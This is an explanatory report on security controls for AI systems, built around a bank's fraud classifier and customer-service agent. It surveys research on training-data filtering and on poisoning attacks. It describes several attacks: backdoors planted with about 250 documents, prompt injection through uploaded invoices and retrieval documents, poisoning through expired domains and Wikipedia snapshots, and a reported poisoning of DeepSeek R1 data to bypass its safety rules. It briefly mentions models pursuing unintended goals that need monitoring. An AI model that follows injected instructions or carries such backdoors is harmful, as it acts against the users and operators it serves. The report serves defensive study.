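# Security Controls for AI Systems: What the Model Can Enforce and What the Surrounding System Must

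## What is the difference between protecting the model and protecting the system around it?

Security controls for AI systems are measures that prevent, detect or limit the harm such systems can cause, whether through a mistake or a deliberate attack. Some controls change the model itself, for example by removing sensitive records from its training data. Others leave the model unchanged and restrict the system around it, such as who may send it questions, which files it may open and which payments it may trigger. Engineers and researchers define these two kinds differently, so the same control can be classified as either.

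### Models, systems and attacks

A model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from data instead of hand-written rules. During training, an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the training examples well. Anyone who copies the weights has a copy of the model. Inference is the use of the trained weights to turn an input into an output, such as a score or category from a predictive model or text from a language model.

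A finished product usually adds other components to the model. With retrieval, software searches a collection of documents when a question arrives and inserts the best-matching passages into the language model's input, so the answer can draw on material absent from the training data. In an agent, the model's output can set off actions without a person approving each one. *AI Security Overview*, part of a free guide from the software-security foundation OWASP, describes agents as a spectrum, from a camera that opens a door to programs that plan and act in a loop without human intervention. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) counts prompts, document stores, memory, tool connections, monitoring and human operators as parts of a language model system, alongside the weights, because a sentence that does nothing in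 an isolated chatbot can do damage in an agent with permission to write to a database.

A bank might run two AI systems. The first is a fraud classifier, a predictive model that scores each card payment between 0 and 1 based on its amount, time, merchant and location. The payment software holds any payment that scores above a threshold. The second is a customer assistant, an agent built on a language model. It answers questions in a chat window, retrieves the bank's terms and the customer's correspondence, reads documents that customers upload, and can issue refunds through the payment system.

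An attacker can exploit both systems. In data poisoning, the attacker plants material in training or reference data to change a model's behaviour. For example, members of a fraud ring might make odd-looking payments and never dispute them, so that the next version of the classifier learns the pattern as normal. In evasion, the attacker changes the input rather than the training data, as when a thief shapes a payment so that its score stays under the threshold. In prompt injection, a language model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction, such as a line in an uploaded invoice that orders a refund. In data extraction, the attacker uses queries to recover private information, such as another customer's address that the assistant memorised in training or retrieved. In theft of weights, the attacker obtains a copy of the model, and OWASP points out that the thief can then use it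 to prepare further attacks efficiently and without anyone noticing.

Harm can also occur without an attacker. If the bank launches a new kind of card, the classifier may score its payments badly because nothing in the training data resembled them. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses "safety" for protection against such unintended failures and "security" for protection against deliberate ones, and illustrates the difference with two ways of checking a message. A checksum, a short number that the sender computes from the message, reveals accidental damage in transit but not deliberate changes, because an attacker can compute a new checksum to match the altered message. A message authentication code reveals both, because computing it also requires a secret key that the attacker lacks. Similarly, an AI control that copes well with unfamiliar card payments may fail against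 a thief who has studied it.

### Three ways of drawing the line

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on preventing severe harm from highly capable AI, sorts controls by when developers apply them. Model-level mitigations belong to training, where developers teach the model to refuse harmful requests or try to remove a dangerous ability altogether. System-level mitigations belong to deployment, and include monitoring traffic for attempted misuse and restricting risky abilities to vetted users. Security for the weights is separate from both, because a thief who has the weights can get around many of the other protections. The paper uses a similar division for a model that itself pursues goals its developers did not intend. Training is the first line of defence. In the second, developers treat the model like an untrusted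 employee, limiting its access and monitoring it constantly.

OWASP's guide divides the controls by profession. Its *Input threats* labels some measures, such as detecting anomalous inputs, as controls for AI engineers, and others, such as deciding who may query the model, as information security controls. These labels help an organisation assign each task to a team, but they are not entirely consistent. *Input threats* puts rate limits, which cap how often a user may query the model, under information security, while the OWASP overview lists them among input and output measures that it describes as typically the work of data and model engineers. The inconsistency is understandable. At the bank, the security team would run the gateway that enforces the cap, but a sensible cap depends on how many queries an attack on the classifier needs, which the data scientists are better placed to estimate.

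Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, classify a defence by the information it uses to decide whether to allow an agent's proposed action. Model-level information is whatever the language model represents or produces, such as its next-word probabilities, its internal state, a refusal, or a written plan. System-level information exists independently of the model and includes people's identities, the recorded authorship of documents, permissions, records of consent, and the concrete action about to run. A defence is model-level if its decision depends only on model-level information and the user's request, and system-level if it depends on system-level information at the point where the action takes effect. A mixed defence uses system-level information to determine which actions are allowed, then lets the model choose among them. They also prove limits on what model-level and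 system-level defences can each guarantee alone.

The table classifies seven common controls under each of the three schemes. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt defined their terms for agents' actions, so the last column extends those definitions to controls that don't judge actions, such as data filtering.

| Control | Shah and colleagues: stage | OWASP: profession | Buckley and Schroeder de Witt: information |
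|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering: removing selected material before training | Training | AI engineering, as data quality control | Model-level, through its effect on the model's outputs |
| Uncertainty estimation: measuring how far to trust an answer | Supports both training and monitoring | No separate control; confidence thresholds appear under anomalous inputs | Model-level |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection: flagging inputs unlike the training data | Deployment, as anomaly detection | AI engineering | Model-level |
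| Output classifiers: scanning answers for harmful or secret content | Deployment, as monitoring | AI engineering | Model-level; mixed if account records also count |
| Rate limits | Weight security, to slow copying through queries | Information security on one page, AI engineering on another | System-level |
| Permissions | Deployment | Information security for access to the model; a separate group for the agent's own privileges | System-level |
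| Weight protection | A separate part beside training and deployment | Information security | System-level |

Every scheme classes data filtering as a model-level control and permissions as a system-level control, but the schemes disagree about output classifiers and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Google DeepMind's scheme puts them at the system level because they operate during deployment, while OWASP assigns them to the people who build models. Under Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's definitions, they are model-level because they rely on the model's inputs or outputs.

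Uncertainty estimation fits worst. Lin and colleagues list confidence thresholds among the mechanisms for safety, which concerns accidents, and this may be why a catalogue of security controls has no entry for them. OWASP instead recommends obscuring the model's confidence from users, since many attacks rely on detailed output. A confidence score can help a bank employee decide which payment to review, but a thief can also use it to learn whether the last adjustment brought the payment closer to approval.

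Google DeepMind's stages can help a developer plan a release, and OWASP's labels can help a manager divide up responsibilities. For judging how well a control will hold against an attacker, the information the control uses to make its decision matters most. A person who writes a document for the assistant to read can influence everything the model computes from it, but can't change the account holder's name in the bank's database by rewording the document. From here on, a model-level control therefore means a protection that works through the model's training, internal state or outputs, and a system-level control means one that software outside the model enforces, using facts such as identity, permissions and the origin of data.

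### Controls near the boundary

Some detectors run outside the model but read its internal state. As a neural network processes an input, each layer computes intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that checks these activations for signs of trouble. Shah and colleagues list probes as a monitoring tool and note that they are fast, need little computing power and are easy to retrain or make stricter. OWASP also lists analyzing activations as one way to spot an anomalous input.

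Suppose the bank attaches such a probe to its assistant, and a customer uploads an invoice that contains a hidden instruction. The instruction cannot switch off the probe, because the probe is separate software. This is an advantage over asking the assistant itself to flag suspicious content. But the invoice also shapes the activations the probe reads, so whoever wrote the invoice has some influence over the result. Although the probe runs outside the model, this report counts it as a model-level control because an attacker would try to defeat it through the model's activations.

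A monitor can use more than text and activations. Shah and colleagues list the user's past conversations, other users' conversations and background information about the user as further possible inputs. For example, the bank's software could stop a refund when the probe raises an alarm and the account is less than a week old. The account's age comes from the bank's records, so the wording of the invoice can't change it.

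Data filtering is a model-level control, even though engineers do it in a data pipeline before the model exists. The pipeline may rely on system-level facts, for example by discarding every document of unknown origin. But once training ends, the pipeline plays no part in the model's answers. Any protection it gave is now in the weights, as things the model did not learn. If someone steals the weights, the stolen copy keeps that protection, but it loses the protection of an output classifier on the bank's server.

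The same fact limits what filtering can do. If the bank removes card numbers from old support transcripts before training the assistant on them, the assistant cannot recite those numbers from memory, but it can still repeat a card number that retrieval puts in its context. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out more generally that a defence against memorisation does not protect against retrieval with overly broad access, and that access control on retrieval does not protect secrets a developer has written into the prompt. A developer therefore needs to know where the information is held before choosing a control.

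### Statistical and deterministic protection

Controls also differ in how they produce a decision. A statistical control uses patterns in past data to estimate whether something is acceptable. The fraud classifier works this way, as do probes, OOD detectors and most output classifiers. The quality of such a control is measured mainly by its false positive rate, which is the share of normal inputs it wrongly flags, and by the share of attacks it misses. Moving the threshold for flagging lowers one rate but raises the other. OWASP advises organisations to test a detector on normal use and set the threshold where the false positive rate is still acceptable.

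If the assistant handles 10,000 ordinary conversations a day, a detector with a false positive rate of 1 per cent interrupts 100 innocent customers. If the detector also misses one attack in a hundred, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent, chance of getting at least one through. This calculation understates the risk, because a real attacker learns from each refusal and can try attacks outside the fixed collection used to measure the miss rate.

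A deterministic protection applies an explicit rule and gives the same result whenever the relevant facts are the same. For example, a rule might allow refunds only to the card used for the purchase. The payment software enforces it by comparing two records, so a cleverly worded invoice doesn't affect the result. The protection can still fail because of a bug, a false record, a route that bypasses the check, or a bad rule.

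Both model-level and system-level controls can be deterministic or statistical. A filter that blocks any answer containing a certain word is deterministic and model-level, but a paraphrase defeats it. Software that flags unusual login times is statistical, although it uses system-level facts. Even an exact rule may not give complete protection. A rate limit can count queries without error, but OWASP notes that it does not stop an attack that succeeds on the first try.

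The rule itself may also be wrong. Suppose the bank's policy allows the assistant to issue refunds for any customer who has logged in, with no limit on the amount or restriction on the recipient. A request to send £4,000 to a stranger's account satisfies the policy, so the software will approve it every time. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt explicitly exclude this problem from the guarantee they prove for their own design. Their proof covers whether everyone who influenced an action had permission for that kind of action, but not whether the permissions match what the organisation intended or whether an amount or recipient is safe. Their full design adds separate checks on such details, but only those that the tool's developer has marked as relevant to authority.

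People can abuse even a well-written policy while staying within it. A customer entitled to claim refunds can claim one for a parcel that arrived, and the permission checks will allow it. The bank may need its fraud classifier to detect the false claim, and the classifier, as a statistical control, will make errors. To catch the missing ceiling, someone has to read the permissions and compare them with what the bank meant to allow. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt treat this policy audit as a separate task that neither a benchmark of the model's resistance to attack nor a formal check of the defence can replace.

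## What can filtering the training data prevent?

Developers filter training data to keep a model from learning something dangerous, such as how to make a virus spread more easily, and to keep out poisoned data that an attacker has planted. The same software can serve both purposes, but poisoned data is harder to filter because it can be about anything and the attacker may know how the filter works. A filter can identify a text about viruses by its subject, and the text's author had no reason to hide it from a filter.

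Most of the research concerns pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from billions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly taken from the web. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, training it further on a much smaller set of examples, for instance to make it refuse harmful requests.

### The steps of a filtering pipeline

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline to remove text about biology that could help someone make a bioweapon. For the main part of pretraining, they chose about 410 million English web documents from a deduplicated collection, one without repeated copies of the same page. Without deduplication, a dangerous page that the filter missed might appear in the training data many times. A smaller final stage used about 89 million documents, with half of the text from the web and the rest from academic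 papers, Wikipedia and collections of questions and answers.

The team then screened the documents by keyword. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on the sensitive topics, and the team kept 6,178 of the terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, 91.6 per cent of the main set, stayed in the training data without further checks. A classifier could then examine the remaining 34.5 million documents, using a small language model that the team had fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. It scored each passage from 0 to 1, and the pipeline removed the whole document if any passage scored above a chosen threshold. Building and running the most compute-intensive version of the pipeline added less than 1 per cent to the compute used for training.

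The last step is an audit, in which people read samples of the results. In an Anthropic study, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read samples of the documents their classifier had flagged and found that the flags were correct. Reading flagged documents can reveal useful ones that the filter removed by mistake. To find dangerous documents that the filter missed, people also have to read a sample of what it kept.

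Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's test score can be a poor guide to how well it filters training data. They compared several classifiers on artificial documents because they had no labelled real ones. The best was a large model that followed written instructions about what counts as harmful. But when they used it as a second check after a smaller, fine-tuned classifier, a language model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the artificial documents differed too much from real web pages.

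### Choosing the threshold

No threshold removes every dangerous document and keeps every harmless one. Suppose 1,000 documents in a collection of one million contain dangerous knowledge. A low threshold might catch 98 per cent of them but wrongly flag 4 per cent of the harmless documents, so the developer would miss 20 dangerous documents and lose 39,960 harmless ones. A higher threshold that catches 80 per cent and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent would miss 200 dangerous documents but lose only 4,995 harmless ones. At either threshold, most of the documents removed are harmless because harmless documents are so much more common.

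O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little. Their keyword screen caught 98 per cent of the dangerous documents in a test set, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were dangerous. Over a third of that test set was dangerous, so the proportion of correct flags is probably lower on ordinary web pages. They set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105, so a passage scoring just above 1 per cent was enough to remove the whole document. This removed 4.96 per cent of the documents in the final stage of training, or about 4.4 million. For another version they raised the threshold to 0.5, which removed 2.02 per cent, or about 1.8 million.

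### Removing dangerous knowledge

To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered. They tested the models' dangerous knowledge with a public set of four-option biology questions, which cover topics related to bioweapons but are not directly hazardous. One version of the test presented all four answers together. In the other, the researchers hid the options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately. Random guessing would score 25 per cent in both.

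| Training data | Dangerous knowledge, options shown (%) | Dangerous knowledge, options hidden (%) | General ability, average of four tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Keyword screen only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Keyword screen, with the classifier added in the final stage | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Keyword screen and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They still scored well above chance when they could compare the options, which may partly reflect shortcuts such as choosing the longest answer. That strategy alone scored 46 per cent on the original question set. The team had therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but some shortcuts may remain. The apparent gains in general ability come mostly from one test of predicting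 the last word of a passage, so the results are better evidence that filtering did little damage than that it made the models more capable.

Chen and colleagues filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data. Accuracy on dangerous questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, while tests of prose, code, mathematics, natural science and general knowledge showed no significant drop. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 percentage points above chance, so the 2.9-point fall removed a third of its advantage over guessing. By the same calculation, the three filters in the table removed between 42 and 50 per cent of the advantage when the answer options were visible. This comparison is only rough because the two studies used different models and questions.

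Both studies removed whole documents, which discards useful text when, for example, an article about indoor farming mentions salmonella in a single sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology intact. They labeled tokens using a tool that breaks a larger model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, such as references to health. They then trained a classifier that needed much less compute on those labels and ran it over the whole collection. In one version of the method, the model could still read the medical tokens as context but did not learn to predict them. The stronger version replaced those tokens with a blank marker.

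Rathi and Radford varied the filter's threshold so that it removed between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did. The difference was largest in their biggest models, which had 1.8 billion weights. After token removal, a model of this size predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. After document filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth.

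Those figures somewhat overstate the method's effect, because the method directly stops the model from practising the prediction of medical words. But the models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When they answered common health questions in their own words, they gave far fewer correct answers, a drop that Rathi and Radford put at tenfold in one passage and up to twentyfold in another.

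When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold and removing more text, provided the model is large enough to learn the useful material from what is left. However, very large models may also be able to learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, and Rathi and Radford's experiments were too small to rule this out.

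Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, and the model filtered by token removal refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. This result contradicts a common objection to filtering, that a model has to know about dangerous subjects to recognise and refuse questions about them. Rathi and Radford think the filtered model only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. The token-filtered model was worse than the unfiltered one at distinguishing between two medical fields, so a developer could not easily make it refuse one and discuss the other. The model trained with document filtering learned the task badly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

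The objection is stronger for bad behaviour than for dangerous facts. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that a model can get only from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, which require no special knowledge.

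Outsiders know little about how leading companies filter their training data. OpenAI wrote in the documentation for its open-weight model that it had filtered pretraining data for hazardous biosecurity knowledge, according to Fortune (2025). Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies reveal very little about their pretraining.

### Resistance to later fine-tuning

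The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download and fine-tune it. An attacker can usually remove refusals and other safeguards added after pretraining within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, because the knowledge they suppress is still in the weights. If filtering kept that knowledge out, the attacker has to teach it to the model.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on papers about the dangerous topics. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best alternatives they tried. One of those alternatives was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its internal processing of dangerous material. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models gained no dangerous knowledge from it.

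The attack still took only about 17 hours on two specialised processors, and running it for longer would cost little. O'Brien and colleagues therefore expect the main obstacle to be getting the data. The collection of papers and test questions they used cost its creators over $200,000, and truly hazardous data might be harder to assemble.

Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for document filtering. They measured how much fine-tuning each model needed to match an unfiltered model on medical text, and compared filtering with a method that tries to erase knowledge after training. Undoing document filtering took about 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing the erasure method, while undoing full token removal took about 13 times as many. The two studies used different subjects, defences and measures of success, so they don't give a single figure for how much protection filtering adds. Chen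 and colleagues left fine-tuning to future work.

### Knowledge supplied after training

A filtered model can still use dangerous information in its input, just as the bank's assistant can repeat a retrieved card number. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary with each question. A search tool could add the same text to a model's input.

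Circuit breaking did better than filtering when the input contained dangerous material, because it made models worse at using that material. Combining the two protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. But none of the models withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the answer in its input.

O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the dangerous text with a search tool could also read it without the model's help. The model may then add little to the danger, though it could still add some if it can explain or combine material that the person wouldn't understand. A company that keeps its weights private can also benefit from this weakness by training a filtered model and connecting it to a specialist database only for trusted users.

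### Keeping out poisoned documents

For poisoning, the important question is how many planted documents an attacker needs. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. In their main experiment, the trigger made the model produce gibberish. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave larger models more training data, as developers normally do.

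Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison models of every size they tested, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 per cent. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data. At 0.1 per cent, a share used in earlier work, the attacker would have to plant about 600 times as much text to poison the largest model.

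The same pattern appeared when they poisoned fine-tuning data so that a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. The bank's assistant might be exposed to this risk if the bank fine-tuned it on past conversations, because customers write part of each one. Adding more ordinary conversations would give little protection.

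This undermines any defence that relies on diluting the poison, and it makes spot checks almost useless. If 250 poisoned documents were hidden among the 410 million web documents in O'Brien and colleagues' main set, an auditor who read 10,000 at random would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of seeing any. For a 95 per cent chance, the auditor would need to read about 4.9 million.

A filter that examines every document can do better. If it catches 60 per cent of 250 poisoned documents, 100 remain, which was too few in the main experiment. The attacker can respond by planting more, but to get 250 past a filter that catches 90 per cent, they would have to plant 2,500. That holds only if the filter keeps catching the same proportion. An attacker who finds a type of document that the filter never flags still needs only 250. Deduplication would not have stopped the attack in the main experiment,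 because each poisoned document combined a different piece of ordinary text with different gibberish.

Souly and colleagues tested fairly simple backdoors and found that further training on clean data gradually weakened one that switched the model's output from English to German. They did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining would survive the safety training that commercial models receive, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. Their experiments therefore show that a small number of documents can plant a backdoor, but not that it would still work in a finished product.

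### Poison that looks harmless

Filters for dangerous knowledge look for particular subjects, but poisoned data may not be about a suspicious subject. The fraud ring that tries to retrain the bank's classifier makes real payments with real cards. A filter that removed every odd-looking payment would also remove the unusual but honest ones the classifier should learn from.

Attackers can also design poison to get past the filter. Bouaziz and colleagues (2025), discussed by Souly and colleagues, used optimisation to teach a model certain responses to prompts that never appeared in its training data, so searching the data for those prompts would find nothing. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a fictional attack in which intelligence agents break into an AI company, work out what its filters miss and fill public code collections with poison that would pass them. They also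 report a real case from 2025, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code collections that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text allowed users to get around the model's safety rules. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, so the case is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

Filtering can miss harmful training data that looks harmless even to a careful reader. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told one language model to act as if it were obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another model on those numbers, which did not mention cats. The second model sometimes showed a preference for cats too, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning. A keyword screen or a classifier that checks the meaning of text would find nothing to remove in such data.

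According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning reliably in several OpenAI models and also showed it in a smaller open-weight one. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is correct, the danger may depend heavily on how developers fine-tune their models. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot easily check this explanation for its models. A developer who fine-tunes on text from another model can still reduce the risk by recording which model produced the text and what instructions that model had.

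## How are data secured and governed outside the model?

A filter checks the content of data, which an attacker can disguise. An organisation can also rely on facts it records separately, such as who supplied a document, who has changed it and who may read it. Data governance and data security are both system-level controls. Data governance is the set of rules, roles and records that determine which data people may use, for what purpose and for how long. Data security enforces those decisions with tools such as encryption and access rules.

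*AI Data Security* (2025) recommends ten practices for protecting AI data, including tracking where data came from, checking that nobody has altered it, and deleting it securely. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote the guidance with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the national cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

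### A customer record's path through the bank

Suppose a customer tells the bank that she did not make a £240 card payment. The bank's record of the dispute contains her name, her card number, the payment details and her written complaint. The bank labels the payment as fraud and adds it to the fraud classifier's training set. It adds the complaint to the correspondence that the customer assistant searches. The table follows the record through eight steps and shows one plausible way to divide the work.

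| Step | Main threats | Main controls | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | False reports; details the bank doesn't need | Identity checks; minimisation; a note of source and purpose | Disputes team |
| Classification | A sensitive record with an ordinary label | Sensitivity labels linked to access rules | Data steward for card disputes |
| Storage | Theft; unnoticed changes | Encryption; access rules; hashes and signatures | Security team and database administrators |
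| Training set | Poisoned examples; personal details that the model memorises | Signed dataset versions; masking; lineage records | Data scientists |
| Retrieval index | Planted documents; theft of the index | Checks on who adds documents; access rules; audits | Assistant's development team |
| Prompt | Disclosure to the model's supplier or another customer | Sending only necessary details; contract terms; separate caches | Development team and purchasing department |
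| Log | An extra, poorly protected copy of the record | Hashes in place of text; retention limits; few readers | Security and compliance teams |
| Deletion | Forgotten copies | A list of all copies; secure erasure; retraining | Data protection officer |

These people carry out policies that someone more senior has to set. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a preprint textbook, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) assign policy to the board or a chief data officer. They warn that organisations often confuse the roles, for example by leaving policy decisions to database administrators who lack the authority to make them.

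Minimisation means collecting and keeping only the data that a purpose requires. The fraud classifier needs the payment details but not the customer's name. The bank should also record why it collected each item, because the customer wrote her complaint to get her money back, not to help train a language model. *Baseline Security Controls*, a list from the US research institute RAND, includes checks that an organisation collects only valid and authorised data.

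Classification determines how strictly the bank protects the record. The NSA and its partners recommend that an AI system's output generally have the same classification as its input. If the assistant summarises the complaint for an employee, the summary is therefore as confidential as the complaint.

Encrypting the stored record makes it unreadable to a thief who copies the disk, but not to an employee who can open it through the bank's software, so access rules have to limit what that employee can read or change. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* matches controls to threats, and links encryption of stored data mainly to disclosure and extraction. Its tables include hashes and digital signatures among the controls for data poisoning.

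### What hashes and signatures can show

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file of any size. The same file always produces the same hash, while changing a single digit produces a different one. With a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to create a second file with the same hash. When the disputes team approves the record, the bank can store its hash, then compute the hash again before training. If the two match, the record has not changed.

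Like a checksum, a hash can't reveal tampering if an intruder can replace it along with the record. A digital signature solves this problem with a pair of linked keys. The signer uses a private key to produce the signature from the record's hash, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Anyone who stole the private key could sign altered records, so the bank has to guard it.

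The NSA and its partners recommend signing the original data and having each person who revises it sign the revision. They also recommend recording changes in a database that allows new entries but no edits to old ones. Engineers should verify the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, they should stop the training and audit the whole database.

A valid signature does not show that the data was reliable when someone signed it. Suppose the customer made the £240 payment herself and lied about it. The disputes team believes her, labels the payment as fraud and signs the record. Every later signature check will succeed, and the classifier will learn from a false label. The bank will also sign accurate records of the fraud ring's odd payments, and because the ring never disputes them, the classifier will learn to treat such payments as legitimate.

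Signatures still help when they are part of a lineage record, which lists where data came from, who changed it, and which datasets and models used it. If the bank discovers that one employee has been approving false disputes, engineers can find every record with that employee's signature and every model trained on those records. Without the lineage record, they might have to distrust the entire training set.

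### Datasets that change after review

The bank keeps its customer records on its own computers, but developers of large models often use data that other people host. Some public image datasets contain only a web address and a caption or label for each image. Developers download the images themselves, perhaps years after the dataset's maintainers compiled the list. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can exploit this delay. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying for them, and whoever buys an expired domain can replace the images at its old addresses.

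Carlini and colleagues examined ten of these datasets. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought domains that hosted at least 0.02 to 0.79 per cent of the images, depending on the dataset. For two large datasets, $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of the images, which is enough for some known poisoning attacks.

Hashes can prevent this attack. The maintainer publishes a hash of each image along with its address, and the download software discards any image that no longer matches its hash. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, the maintainers of six of the datasets published SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download tool.

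A strict hash check can discard a lot of usable data. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of the Conceptual Captions dataset with a new download in 2023. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have removed 62 per cent of the images that were still available. Many of the changes may have been harmless, since resizing or cropping a photo also changes its hash. A perceptual hash tolerates small visual changes and would keep more images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's perceptual hash.

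The hash check also assumes that the maintainer is honest and that nobody poisoned the original list. Carlini and colleagues' second attack poisons the data before a maintainer could compute any hash. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, and the timing was predictable enough for an attacker to insert a false statement just before an article was due to be copied. Volunteers might remove the statement from the website within hours, but it would stay in the snapshot. A hash would then confirm only that developers had received the snapshot as Wikipedia released it, including the false statement.

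Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could have reached 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia articles, though they expected editing limits and bans to keep the real figure lower. They proposed holding back each snapshot while trusted moderators correct it. They calculated that giving moderators a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits they catch from 50 to 90 per cent. A patient attacker could still make subtle changes that human reviewers accept.

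Ordinary web crawls are harder to protect because they have neither a trusted original to hash nor moderators to review changes. The NSA and its partners advise organisations not to use web-crawled data they can't check themselves until there are better ways to establish trust in it. A bank that buys a language model can't easily follow this advice, because the model's developer has usually trained it on such data already. The agencies suggest that buyers ask for assurances about the training sources and for certification that those sources contain no known compromised data, though this certification doesn't cover poisoned data the developer hasn't found.

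The bank can have the same problem with its own files. If data scientists approve a list of documents on a shared drive, a colleague could edit one before training starts. Hashing the documents at approval would reveal the edit. A mismatch would also be less of a problem than in a public dataset, because someone at the bank could review the new version.

### Training sets, indexes and prompts

A database can limit each record to the people who have permission to read it, but a model trained on that record may reproduce parts of it for anyone who can send it questions. RAND lists encryption of stored data among the defences against attackers who reconstruct training data from a model's answers. Encryption can help only indirectly, because whoever trains the model normally has to decrypt the records first.

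Masking is a more direct defence. Before the record enters the training set, software replaces the customer's name and card number with invented but realistic values. The classifier can still learn from the payment. Masking the written complaint is harder because the customer might mention an illness or a neighbour's name anywhere in the text. Another option is differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much any one person's record can affect the result. More noise gives stronger privacy but usually makes the model less accurate.

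A retrieval index can change the assistant's behaviour without any training. Software builds the index by dividing the bank's correspondence into passages and converting each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that the search can match passages to questions. If the complaint misstates the bank's refund rules, the assistant could repeat the mistake as soon as the complaint is indexed. The same error in training data would have no effect until the next training run, but it would then be harder to remove.

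Darapaneni and colleagues describe how an attacker could write a document that the search finds for common questions and put an instruction to approve refunds in it. An attacker could also fill the prompt with long passages, leaving no room for the one that contains the real rule. Their recommended controls include recording who added each document, reviewing documents from outside the organisation, retrieving passages from several sources and auditing the collection.

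The index of embeddings should have at least the same protection as the original documents. Darapaneni and colleagues cite research that reconstructed most of a text from its embedding, so a thief who copies the index could recover much of the complaint. The index should also have permissions that limit which passages each user can retrieve.

When the customer asks about her dispute, parts of her complaint go into the assistant's prompt. If another company runs the language model, that company also receives them and may briefly store part of the prompt in a cache to speed up later requests. The bank can't inspect this cache, so it has to limit the cache's use by contract.

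The bank might also keep a cache of earlier answers and reuse them when someone asks a similar question. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that this could give one person an answer meant for another. They recommend keeping personal data out of the cache, separating cached answers by access level, and deleting an answer whenever a document it cites changes.

### Logs and deletion

The bank needs logs to investigate mistakes. If the assistant wrongly promises a refund, the log should show whether the correct rule was in the prompt. The search failed if the rule was missing, while the model contradicted the rule if it was present. Darapaneni and colleagues tested this method on 600 simulated wrong answers, and it identified the correct cause in 91 per cent of them. Real cases may be harder, because the bank would have to estimate whether the retrieved passages were sufficient and whether the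 answer followed from them.

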